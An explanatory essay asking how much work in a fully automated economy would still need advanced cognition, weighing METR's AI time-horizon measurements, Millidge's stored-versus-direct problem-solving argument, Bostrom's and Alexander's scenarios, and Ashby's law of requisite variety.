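# Which high-level tasks would still need advanced cognition in a fully automated economy

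## What the question is and the ideas needed to follow it

A fully automated economy is one in which machines can perform every economically valuable task, mental as well as physical. No such economy exists. Much of the writing about it concerns what would happen to people's wages and property, and how people would spend their time. A narrower question is how much of the work would still need hard thinking after machines had run everything for a long time, and who or what would do that thinking.

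Suppose a power grid made of ordinary parts has run without human operators for fifty years. Protective relays open a circuit breaker whenever the current passes a set threshold. Controllers adjust the generators' output to hold the frequency steady. A scheduling program sets tomorrow's output from a forecast of demand, and maintenance robots replace each transformer at the age when earlier ones of its type began to fail. The records cover thousands of storms, heatwaves and breakdowns, and nearly every new event resembles an old one that has a working response on file.

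Little of this requires demanding thought, because engineers worked out the thresholds and schedules decades earlier. Other events are harder to handle, such as a transformer failing in a way that matches no record, the grid having to extend across seabed where nobody has laid cable, or a neighbouring grid changing the terms on which it shares power for reasons its owner keeps private. Each of these may call for fresh thought, or a larger stock of procedures might cover them too. Any fresh thought they do need could come from an engineer or an AI system.

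### Two questions that look like one

The grid raises two questions. The first is whether a task needs advanced cognition, meaning the ability to model an unfamiliar situation and work out a new solution. The second is whether a person or a machine supplies that cognition. Debates about automation tend to conflate the two because a person stops doing the job either way. A machine can take over a job because it thinks as well as the person did, or because the job can be done without that thinking. For example, automatic telephone exchanges replaced human operators with banks of switches that had no model of anything.

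Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes both kinds of replacement. A maker of car batteries replaces its inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the better ones, and its chief executive with a superintelligent program that runs the business. Only the chief executive's replacement thinks. Alexander then removes the owners and customers too, until algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that sell to one another. The smallest economy he describes has two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel, each buying from the other below a fixed price. This loop involves no people and no thought. Alexander doubts he could tell whether a whole economy might settle into such a loop, and he does not expect the future to look like his picture. But the essay shows that an economy without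 people could contain a lot of advanced cognition or almost none.

Each question has two answers, so a task can fall into any of four positions. A relay is a machine doing work that needs no advanced cognition, and a technician who resets it from a printed checklist is a person doing work of the same sort. An engineer and an AI system might each trace the cause of a blackout unlike any before it, and that does need advanced cognition. For the economy as a whole, three views matter:

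- The *rarity view* is that stored procedures and simple systems would come to handle almost everything, so that it would hardly matter who did the thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised this possibility.
- The *machine-supply view* is that hard problems would keep arriving and machines would solve them.
- The *human-supply view* is that hard problems would keep arriving and people would solve at least some of them, perhaps because machine time was worth more elsewhere, or because other people wanted a human being to decide.

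A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo is relevant to the choice between machine supply and human supply because it separates the work that growth depends on from the work that it does not. The grouping into three views is a reconstruction from authors who were working on different problems, and one person could hold the rarity view about power grids and the machine-supply view about physics.

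### The terms

*Full automation* is the state in which machines can perform every economically valuable task, whether or not people still do some of them. For example, if self-driving cars could make every journey that a human driver could, driving would meet the definition even if many people still drove for pleasure.

Either a person or a machine may have *advanced cognition*, as defined above. For example, a driver uses it when they find the only bridge washed away, work out from the terrain that a forestry track probably leads to a ford, and get across. The definition does not depend on whether the thinker is conscious or thinks in a human way.

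A *less capable system* is anything that works without advanced cognition: a fixed rule, a controller such as a thermostat, a small model trained for one job, a market procedure such as a sealed-bid auction, or a migrating bird's instinct to fly south. "Less capable" refers to the range of situations a system can handle. Within that range, it may perform far better than anything with advanced cognition. For example, a relay can open a breaker in a fraction of a second, well before an engineer could read the dial.

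*Direct problem-solving* means working out an answer afresh, by search or by reasoning. A *stored solution* is an answer worked out once and reused with little effort. Someone new to a city who studies a map to find a way to the office is solving the problem directly. By the second month, the same person walks the route while thinking about something else. Someone had to work out that route first, and it fails when a street is closed unless the walker notices and knows what to do next.

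A task may require direct problem-solving, with fresh computation every time, and still not need advanced cognition. A satellite-navigation program computes a new route for every trip, but it does so by applying a fixed procedure to a map that people drew for it, and it can't work without that map. Similarly, the genetic algorithm in Alexander's battery company uses no knowledge of what a battery is for when it searches. A task needs advanced cognition when nobody has already described the situation well enough for a simple search to work.

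### Share and amount

Several disagreements about this subject depend on whether one measures the *share* of decisions that need advanced cognition or the *absolute amount*. Suppose the grid makes a million decisions in its first year, and 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, need advanced cognition. Fifty years later the grid is larger and makes a billion decisions a year, of which 100,000 need advanced cognition. The absolute amount has risen tenfold even though the share has fallen to 0.01 per cent.

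The amount of advanced thinking is the share of work that needs it multiplied by the total quantity of work, so it grows whenever the total grows faster than the share shrinks. Someone who argues that advanced thinking would become rare and someone who argues that there would be more of it than ever may therefore both be right about the same economy. Whether a typical machine would need to be clever depends on the share, while the amount determines whether there would be enough hard problems to occupy a few thousand engineers or a few billion people.

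How much of the work counts as hard thinking also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose each of those 100,000 hard decisions takes 10,000 times as much computing as a routine one. Hard decisions would then make up one in ten thousand of all decisions but use about half of the grid's computing. A claim that advanced cognition would be "rare" is therefore hard to assess until its author specifies the unit. Even a small share can be important, since one undiagnosed fault can keep the whole grid from supplying power.

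Three tasks are good tests of the rarity view because each lacks the usual source of stored solutions. The first is expansion into new resources, such as a deep ore body or another planet, where procedures that worked at home may rest on assumptions that no longer hold. The second is diagnosing a rare failure, a fault that occurs at random and so seldom that few or no earlier cases exist, even though the surroundings are familiar. The third is coordination among independent centres, which are firms, states, settlements or AI systems that make their own decisions and hold information that others lack. A centre may change its behaviour in response to the procedures its neighbours adopt. If less capable systems could manage all three tasks, it would be hard to name ordinary work they could not do.

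### How long a task AI systems can complete

Full automation is hypothetical. The best-known measure of progress towards it is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). At the time, models were reaching top scores on individual benchmarks faster and faster, and no common scale existed for comparing models as far apart as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (2024).

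The idea is to measure the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average make the attempt, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then gets six independent runs at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form gives the chance of success on a task of human length *t* as

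p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It is a measure of difficulty and not of running time; models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

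METR previously estimated that time horizons double every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its suite in January 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR published the latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still roughly 3.6 months.

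The models did worse on the November METR tests that called for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both news accounts are second-hand, so the week-long figure deserves some caution.

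The growth rate looks more reliable than any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the AI systems than 2-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

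METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than insiders. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

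The horizon is also an imperfect measure of advanced cognition because a task's length doesn't show how novel it is. A forty-hour task may consist of familiar steps, while a ten-minute one may require an idea nobody has had. METR does exclude length that comes only from repetition, since it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. But a model may complete such a task by recalling patterns from training, by reasoning afresh, or by some mixture, and we can't tell which from the horizon.

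Records of real work give lower estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used figures from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. He estimated about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the models' favour for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Naam cites an estimate that insiders may be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, which could explain much of the gap but not all.

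The same records show that the agents improved. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The kind of work seems to have mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. However, the tasks in each group may also have differed in length.

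## The case that advanced thinking would become rare

The figures from METR and OpenAI cover machines that are still learning to do work people already do. The view that advanced thinking would become rare concerns a much later stage, when machines have done the same work for so long that they have already encountered nearly every problem in it. Nobody has made the full case for this view, so it has to be reconstructed from a novel about vanished aliens, a philosopher's worries about competition between digital minds, a blogger's picture of companies without people, and a recent essay on the economics of knowledge. Some parts of the case are much stronger than others.

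### Mastery as instinct

The boldest version of this case comes from Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), in which people have searched the galaxy for centuries without finding anyone like themselves. The novel offers an answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of older civilisations if the galaxy is old and habitable. The astronomer Milan Ćirković notes in an essay also called *Permanence* that Earth-like planets began to form about 9.3 billion years ago and that their average age is about 6.4 billion years, compared with 4.56 billion for Earth. A typical civilisation elsewhere could therefore have a head start of more than a billion years.

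Schroeder's astrobiologists discover that a species can travel between stars for millions of years, but that none stays self-aware for its whole history. Their explanation, which Ćirković calls *adaptationist*, is that a trait lasts only as long as it gives its owners an advantage. Intelligence evolved because it helped animals deal with unforeseen situations. Once a species masters a situation, it responds by instinct and no longer needs to think. One character points out that our ancestors must have thought hard about how to throw a spear, whereas we now throw without considering ballistics. Physics and chemistry still take thought only because we haven't mastered them. A species that had mastered them could "maintain a technological infrastructure without needing to *think* about it".

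Schroeder's suggestion amounts to saying that everything a civilisation does could end up like the power grid's protective relays.

The novel also contains a different argument, which compares people with crocodiles. People might move into a swamp and live there using elaborate machinery, but over thousands or millions of years there will be uprisings, system failures and religious wars. Once something disrupts the society that maintains the machinery, the crocodiles take over again, since they only need to swim and eat. The builders of Dis, a civilisation about three billion years old, learn that this happened to everyone before them. They try to avoid it, but their own descendants, who have no tools, culture or records, still replace them.

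This second argument doesn't support the view that advanced thinking would become rare in an automated economy. It ends in a world without thought, but also without an economy, because animals that are well adapted to swimming don't run power grids. If anything, the crocodile example is evidence against the idea that a species could maintain its technology by instinct. Infrastructure that nobody could rethink would be the easiest kind for a war or a system failure to destroy.

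Ćirković discusses two scientists whose ideas are related to the mastery argument. In 1987 the palaeontologist David Raup speculated that animals on other planets might have evolved the ability to communicate by radio. Such animals would have radio without engineering it, and they might keep it for longer than a civilisation whose habits change. The astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov, developing an idea from a short story by Vladimir Khlumov, went further. He argued that if a finite amount of information describes the world completely, a civilisation could eventually process all of it and have no further use for intelligence. But a short description can leave an enormous amount to work out. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody has worked out the best move in every position.

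Ćirković thought Schroeder's idea deserved scrutiny but did not endorse it. Centauri Dreams' *A Novel Solution to Fermi's Paradox* (2005) presented Ćirković's essay to general readers in the same spirit. One of his objections is that a civilisation could plan against its own decline by building layers of safety mechanisms, each starting up when the previous ones fail. Every mechanism would eventually fail, but the civilisation could keep adding more. He also notes that adaptationism explains mass extinctions poorly, since luck may matter more in a sudden catastrophe than a species' past success at adapting. A civilisation that lived by instinct would be exposed to the same kind of event. Later in 2005, he and two colleagues published a fuller rebuttal.

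The reasoning also has a gap. Schroeder's character says that whatever we have mastered becomes instinctive "by definition". That may be true, but it doesn't establish how much remains to be mastered, or whether unforeseen situations ever run out.

### Minds taken apart

Schroeder's character treats consciousness and thinking as if losing one meant losing the other. But a chess program can find moves that grandmasters miss without showing any sign of being conscious. The distinction matters even more in the work of Nick Bostrom, who made one argument about consciousness and another about thinking.

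In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom described what he called the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, in which uploads (human minds copied into computers) compete in an economy. An upload could hire modules when it needed to do arithmetic, put its thoughts into words, or manage its affairs according to its goals, instead of maintaining those abilities itself. Some uploads might prefer to do these things themselves, but they would be less efficient, and the others would outcompete them over time. Eventually standard suppliers would perform every function, and no whole mind would be left.

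He recognised that this could fail if a mathematics module worked only with a language module built to match it, and both needed an executive module built to match them. The cheapest arrangement could then be a bundle much like a human mind, and hiring out the modules separately would be unprofitable.

Ten years later, Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Unconscious outsourcers?". The passage, excerpted as Bostrom (2014), *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, is about consciousness. Competition could push digital minds further from the human design, either because engineers build AI from scratch or because uploads keep modifying themselves. Pleasure and pain might disappear if another system of motivation worked better. The whole workforce might end up with no experiences.

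Such a workforce could still think extremely well. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex quotes another passage of the book, in which Bostrom describes a society that contains structures more intelligent than anything on Earth today but no conscious beings. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". On the question of cognition, the passage fits the machine-supply view.

The claim that advanced thinking would become rare is easily confused with the claim that consciousness would. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, describes Bostrom's earlier scenario as one in which we "offload all of our thought to non-conscious external programs". But a program that takes over someone's thinking still has to do the thinking. An executive module that works out what its client wants and invests accordingly has a hard job, whether or not it is conscious.

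Outsourcing does support the claim that most of the things doing cognitive work would be narrow, and that few would have the all-round ability of a person. The conclusion that there would be little advanced cognition anywhere also requires most modules to run on stored solutions. Competition is a reason to expect this, because an accounting module that keeps deriving the rules of arithmetic will cost more than one that simply applies them, and its customers will leave. This extension uses Bostrom's mechanism, but he did not make it himself.

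Alexander came closer to making this case. His Slate Star Codex post describes an extreme version of Bostrom's competition, in which tiny agents compete on timescales of less than a microsecond and any agent that fails to take the most profitable action dies out. With few exceptions, they act entirely on reflex. A reply below the post explains that reflexes could be good enough because a superintelligence has optimised the agents in advance, making itself obsolete in the process. This is perhaps the clearest statement of the view that advanced thinking would become rare. Advanced cognition becomes like building a dam, an enormous effort that a society makes once.

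The picture holds only once technology has reached its physical limits and stopped improving, a condition Alexander states in passing. Before then, an agent with excellent reflexes would lose to a rival that had thought of something new. Another commenter doubted that reflexes would be enough even afterwards, because each agent's surroundings consist largely of other agents, who may feed it false information and become harder to predict as they get smarter.

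Alexander's later essay, *Ascended Economy?*, is mostly about the loss of people rather than the loss of thought. Its algorithm-run companies might invent space travel, and he expects people would eventually have to regard them as superintelligent AIs. He also gives a reason to doubt that thoughtless loops, like the one between the steel and mining-robot companies, would be common. The earliest companies sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and so on. Every company therefore exists because of some human demand, and nobody has a motive to pay for a loop that serves no one.

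A loop could still form by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. Simple rules kept the process going, and neither program could detect that the price was absurd. The example shows that economic activity can continue without thought, but it gives little reason to think such activity would keep producing anything useful.

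### Why a stored answer is usually cheaper

Schroeder and Bostrom explain why thinking might disappear where it isn't worthwhile, but they say little about when it is. The AI researcher Beren Millidge addressed that question in a July 2026 essay, which he calls speculative. It is the most detailed argument that advanced thinking would become rare.

Millidge starts by distinguishing between solving a problem directly and reusing a stored solution. A single task can involve both, and a forum post on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, his earlier essay on the distinction, suggests treating them as the ends of a spectrum. A cook who follows a recipe but replaces a missing ingredient is somewhere in between.

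Millidge argues that the same progress that would give a future civilisation far more computing power for solving problems directly also makes it easier to keep and share answers. Such a civilisation would therefore have less need to reason everything out afresh. His main example is the internet. People who could work out how to fix a tap watch a video instead, and programmers increasingly ask a language model. Much of what the model supplies was already available in official documentation and forum posts, but the model makes it easier to find the relevant pieces and fit them to the problem at hand.

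Millidge gives no formula for the trade-off, but his costs fit a simple one. Let *F* be the cost of working out an answer afresh, *r* the cost of finding and adapting a stored one, and *m* the total cost of storing the answer and keeping it usable. If a problem comes up *n* times, solving it once and reusing the answer is cheaper than solving it every time when

(n − 1)(F − r) > m

Suppose reasoning through a problem afresh uses 1,000 units of resources, reusing a stored answer uses 10, and storing and maintaining that answer uses 9,900. Each reuse saves 990 units, so ten reuses offset the storage and upkeep. Knowledge is also unusually easy to share, since a million machines can use the same answer without wearing it out. A large economy of similar machines might reuse an answer ten times within a second.

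Under this formula, cheaper computing would not by itself bring back fresh reasoning. If all three costs fall to a hundredth of their old level, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and the choice stays the same. Fresh reasoning becomes more competitive only if its cost falls relative to the costs of storage, search and upkeep. It is also the cheaper choice whenever a problem occurs only once, because a stored answer would never be reused.

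Each cost of reuse could become a problem. Millidge divides them roughly as follows:

- *Storing.* A reusable piece of an AI mind might occupy petabytes or exabytes, which is to say millions or billions of gigabytes. The archive would also reflect all the computing a civilisation had ever done, so an old civilisation might need a great deal of storage compared with its current computing power.
- *Searching.* With a good index, the cost of a search rises only with the logarithm of the size of the archive. If each step narrows the field to a tenth, it takes six steps to find one answer among a million and nine to find one among a billion. Distance is a bigger obstacle, and Millidge expects space probes far from home to work out for themselves things that their makers already know.
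- *Adapting.* A stored answer may be in an old format or rest on slightly different concepts, and somebody has to make it fit. Many websites from the 1990s no longer work, although nothing about digital information requires it to decay.
- *Refreshing.* A civilisation has to keep updating its old answers so that newer minds can still find and understand them. Millidge compares this to computer memory that loses its contents unless a circuit keeps rewriting them.

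The cost of refreshing leads Millidge to treat knowledge as a form of capital. Direct problem-solving adds to the stock, and the stock depreciates. He borrows from the Solow–Swan model of economic growth, in which an economy stops accumulating capital once it needs all its investment to replace what wears out. In symbols, if *K* is the stock of solutions, *N* the number of solutions a civilisation can find or restore in a year, and *δ* the fraction that goes stale each year, the stock grows at the rate

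dK/dt = N − δK

and stops growing when K = N/δ. A civilisation that can find or restore 1,000 solutions a year and loses 2 per cent of its stock will get stuck at 50,000, assuming that restoring an old solution takes as much effort as finding a new one. Better technology would raise *N* and lower *δ*, and growth would resume. Millidge thinks this limit is far off, and that ordinary failures of organisation would hold back people and firms long before it did. He expects the stock of knowledge to keep growing relative to the flow of new reasoning, as the stock of physical capital grows when an economy advances.

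### The sphere

Millidge then pictures everything a civilisation has worked out as a sphere. The answers inside are easy to look up, while new problems lie at the surface, and expanding the sphere requires direct problem-solving. As the sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area.

The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius and the surface to the square. Doubling the radius therefore makes the volume eight times as large and the surface four times as large. New thinking halves relative to stored knowledge, but the amount of it quadruples. Setting everything to 1 at the start gives:

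| Radius | Stored knowledge (volume) | New thinking (surface) | New thinking relative to stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1/100 |

For the power grid, which began with 10,000 hard decisions in a million, doubling the radius would produce 40,000 hard decisions among roughly eight million. The share would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. To reach 0.01 per cent, the radius would have to grow a hundredfold, and there would then be 100 million hard decisions a year.

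The sphere analogy supports the rarity view only if "rare" means a small share, because it also implies that the total amount of advanced thinking would be greater than ever. Millidge himself expects direct problem-solving to increase, and calls it "vanishingly rare" only in relative terms.

Even the claim that the share of new thinking would shrink depends on the shape that knowledge is assumed to have. Millidge says the sphere is "only a metaphor", and nothing about knowledge makes it three-dimensional. Problems can differ in many respects, each of which might count as a dimension. In *d* dimensions, the ratio of surface to volume is proportional to the volume raised to the power −1/*d*. When the stock of knowledge grows a thousandfold, the share of new thinking falls to a tenth in three dimensions, but only to about half in ten. If the boundary were jagged, with every answer opening several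 new questions, the share might not fall at all.

Millidge's own account raises a further difficulty, which is upkeep. The work of refreshing old knowledge grows with the volume of the sphere, since every answer inside can go out of date. Some of that work is simple, such as converting files to a new format, but he also includes harder work, such as resolving contradictions and finding new connections between ideas. He even suggests that a mature civilisation might spend a fairly large part of its intellectual effort on understanding itself and its past. If a fixed fraction of upkeep needs advanced cognition, the share of work that needs it stops falling once upkeep outweighs discovery, a possibility the sphere leaves out.

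Correcting other simplifications in the geometry would favour the rarity view. Volume measures how many answers exist, not how often anyone uses them. Machines might use the answer to a common problem a trillion times before a civilisation doubled its stock of answers, so the share of *decisions* that need fresh thought could fall much faster than the geometry implies. A civilisation also need not push outwards everywhere at once. If it lost interest in most of the surface, the amount of new thinking could stay flat or even decline.

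### Few all-round thinkers

Millidge also expects most minds to become specialists. Some would still reason from first principles, but only within one narrow field. Humans can learn, reason from scratch, remember what worked before and look after themselves. Our ancestors needed all of these abilities because they had no civilisation to rely on. A mind that can get any skill it lacks from elsewhere needs far fewer of its own.

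Millidge compares these specialists, which like Bostrom's modules would be parts of something larger, to the cells of a body. A liver cell has lost nearly all the abilities it would need to live alone, but the animal it belongs to can find food and escape predators. General ability would likewise become rare among individual minds but reappear in "super-minds" made of many of them. He estimates that a super-mind might span the inner solar system if its parts could wait minutes or hours for messages.

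Whether advanced cognition is rare in such a world depends on whether one counts individual minds or the system they form. Hardly any of a trillion minds could run a colony alone, but the super-mind they formed could, and it might be better at unfamiliar problems than any person has ever been. The outsourcing that Millidge and Bostrom each describe would leave few general thinkers among individual minds, but it gives little reason to think that the whole system would be unable to think or would have no need to.

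### The assumptions

Millidge assumes that many AI minds exist and that no single ruler or small group of agents has absorbed the rest. He also assumes that computing power, storage and above all bandwidth, the rate at which minds can exchange information, have increased enormously. Minds in his scenario can share their contents directly and even merge, but they keep some individuality. Not every conclusion depends on all of these conditions.

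Millidge says the question would become largely meaningless if one ruler controlled everything. That is true of his claim about specialists, since there would be no population of separate minds among which general ability could become rare. But his claim about the resources that thinking uses would still apply, because a single mind also has to choose between remembering an answer and working it out again. Millidge already treats an individual's memories as stored solutions.

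Low bandwidth would weaken the argument more. In the formula above, it raises *r*, the effort of finding and adapting a stored answer, and once *r* reaches *F* there is no reason to reuse one. Millidge compares human minds, which can exchange knowledge only through language, to feudal Japan with a single port open to foreign trade. Such minds have to keep many abilities of their own and often rediscover what others already know. An economy with slow links between its parts would therefore contain more fresh reasoning than Millidge expects, much of it duplicated.

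The ability to share and merge matters for a similar reason. A person can download a textbook on surgery in a second and still need years to become a surgeon. If AI minds were equally unable to take in skills directly, they could receive answers quickly but not absorb them, and specialists would find it harder to borrow each other's skills. If minds merged so thoroughly that no individuality remained, the result would again be one large thinker instead of a society of narrow ones. Millidge thinks this distinction may disappear anyway as coordination improves, because a perfectly coordinated economy of specialists could also be described as a single super-mind.

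Stored answers also have to stay correct, a condition missing from his list. Refreshing an archive keeps old answers readable, but they can still become wrong as the world changes. A maintenance schedule for a transformer, for example, is useful only as long as transformers keep failing in the same way. Where conditions change faster than anyone can retest the old answers, a larger archive mainly adds to the wrong answers that a machine might treat as correct.

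## The case that some work would always demand it

The case against the rarity view starts from the fact that no archive can hold the answer to a problem nobody has met. The question is then whether a stock of answers could ever grow large enough for this limit not to matter. The case is again a reconstruction, drawn from writing on animal physiology, the organisation of companies and extraterrestrial life.

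### Enough different responses

The mathematical part comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) sets out the *law of requisite variety*. Ashby describes a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each pair. A controller such as a thermostat is in the second player's position and has to keep the outcome the same whatever the disturbance.

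Suppose that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so *R* responses can produce it for at most *R* disturbances. *D* possible disturbances therefore lead to at least *D*/*R* different outcomes.

For example, demand on a small grid might jump by anything from 0 to 7 megawatts, with all eight sizes equally likely, while a bank of batteries can supply 0, 1, 2 or 3 megawatts in reply. Eight disturbances and four responses leave at best two outcomes:

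| Jump in demand (MW) | Batteries supply (MW) | Shortfall left (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |

The disturbances carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits and the responses can cancel log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which leaves 1 bit, or two equally likely outcomes. Only more responses can reduce this further. The law applies to the number of outcomes, not their severity. A real engineer would run the batteries at full power for the four largest jumps, which would leave smaller but more varied shortfalls.

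The law is a theorem about tables, so no new circuit or material can overcome it. But it limits clever controllers as much as simple ones. A genius with four switches can't hold the grid any steadier than a fixed rule that uses the same four switches well. The law requires a large repertoire, which a controller can have by storing many solutions. The law implies a need for advanced cognition only if somebody must still invent the missing responses.

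The surroundings can also reduce the number of responses needed. If the grid's heavy turbines smoothed out small differences, so that jumps of 0 and 1 had the same effect, as did 2 and 3, and so on, four responses could be enough to hold a single outcome. When each response gives the same outcome for *k* different disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to D/(kR). Ashby includes this case, and contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blunts many kinds of blows, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to parry each thrust.

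People often quote the law without this allowance. F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn object to that version in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), and give the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. Those two actions are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poison in quite a complicated environment.

### A table of every answer

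A related argument is that a complete archive would be too large for any civilisation to write, let alone test. Suppose the right response depends on 300 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each of 300 circuit breakers is open or closed. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10⁸⁰, so the archive would need about twenty billion entries per atom.

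But hardly anything needs such a table, because most states can be treated the same way. Ashby describes a gas-heated incubator containing a capsule that swells as it warms, which reduces the flame. The capsule responds the same way to a cold draught and an open door, and it doesn't need a list of causes because the same correction works for all of them.

He also gives an example with an even larger number. A draught, sunshine or a cold object may disturb a water bath at any moment. A run of 400 such events can happen in 3⁴⁰⁰ ways, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁹⁰, yet a machine with three rules can handle every possible sequence by applying one rule to each event as it comes.

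The number of rules grows when conditions interact. If each of the 300 breakers can be handled separately, 300 rules are enough. If every pair needs its own rule, the total is 44,850, and if every group of three needs one, it is about 4.5 million. An automated economy could store all of those. Groups of ten would require about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ rules, and few of those combinations would ever have occurred. So the size of the table matters only for tightly connected systems, where the right action for one part depends on the state of many others.

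Ashby calls a regularity that makes a problem smaller a *constraint*. He points out that finding one can make an impossible task of regulation possible, and that this may be the only hope for a controller of fixed capacity. His point supports both sides of the argument. A constraint lets a simple machine take over, but the first person to notice that draughts and open doors need the same correction had to understand something about heat. On the rarity view, a civilisation does this thinking only once.

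Ashby himself thought problems that occur only once were uncommon. His example is an observatory preparing for a supernova, which its director is unlikely to see twice. Because the kind of event is known, the director can still draw up a table beforehand showing where and when the star might appear and which photographic plate to use.

Harder cases arise when a constraint stops holding. In a discussion of Millidge's earlier essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, one commenter noted that a learned policy can look like a direct problem-solver on the cases it was trained on and behave arbitrarily differently elsewhere. For example, if a house catches fire, its thermostat will turn the heating off. That is the correct response to a warm room, but the thermostat cannot detect that the reason for the rule no longer applies.

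### Where the proposals come from

Competition might find the constraints without anyone thinking. If enough firms try different methods and the bad ones go bankrupt, the survivors could have good methods that nobody understands. The essayist Gwern Branwen considers this idea in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, where he calls a free market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares offers and arrives at a price, but someone or something else has to come up with the offers. For instance, a company can put its cleaning out to tender, but the winning contractor still has to decide who cleans what and when, and won't do that by holding an auction among the cleaners.

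Gwern describes two levels of process. The outer process, such as bankruptcy among firms or death among animals, is slow and simple. It doesn't identify causes, but it measures what ultimately matters. The inner process, such as a planning department or a brain, is much faster and cleverer, but it usually works towards a substitute for the real goal, which can mislead it. For example, a company may add daily users for years while losing money, until it goes bankrupt.

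The inner process is useful because the outer one gives so little information. A firm may make billions of decisions and then learn only whether it survived, which is one bit of information about all of them. Gwern compares methods of training AI systems to show how much it helps to link results to particular decisions. An evolutionary method tries many random variants and keeps those that score well. A method that traces the score back to the system's own decisions, even crudely, needs only a third to a tenth as many trials. PILCO, a program that builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can learn to balance a pole on a cart in about ten attempts. Standard methods that don't build a model can struggle to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computing that it can't handle problems much harder than the pole.

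Some systems combine the levels. DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game *Quake*. Within each match, an agent learned from points for things like taking a flag. Between matches, a selection process compared agents only by match results and replaced weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. An agent trained only on points might have scored heavily while its team lost, but learning from results alone would have been very slow.

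Simple systems have a large role in this account. The outer process needs no advanced cognition, and the clever inner process can't safely do without that outer process. The inner process may also end up simple. Gwern describes a maze in which the reward occasionally switches between left and right. Working out the best choice from first principles soon becomes intractable, but a trained system may only need to count its recent failures and change sides after a certain number.

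A proposal also doesn't have to come from a thinker. Evolution produced the brain, and the genetic algorithm in Scott Alexander's imaginary battery company produces designs. Gwern's comparison therefore supports the claim that thinking reduces the number of trials needed. When trials are cheap and give results quickly, an economy could run more of them instead.

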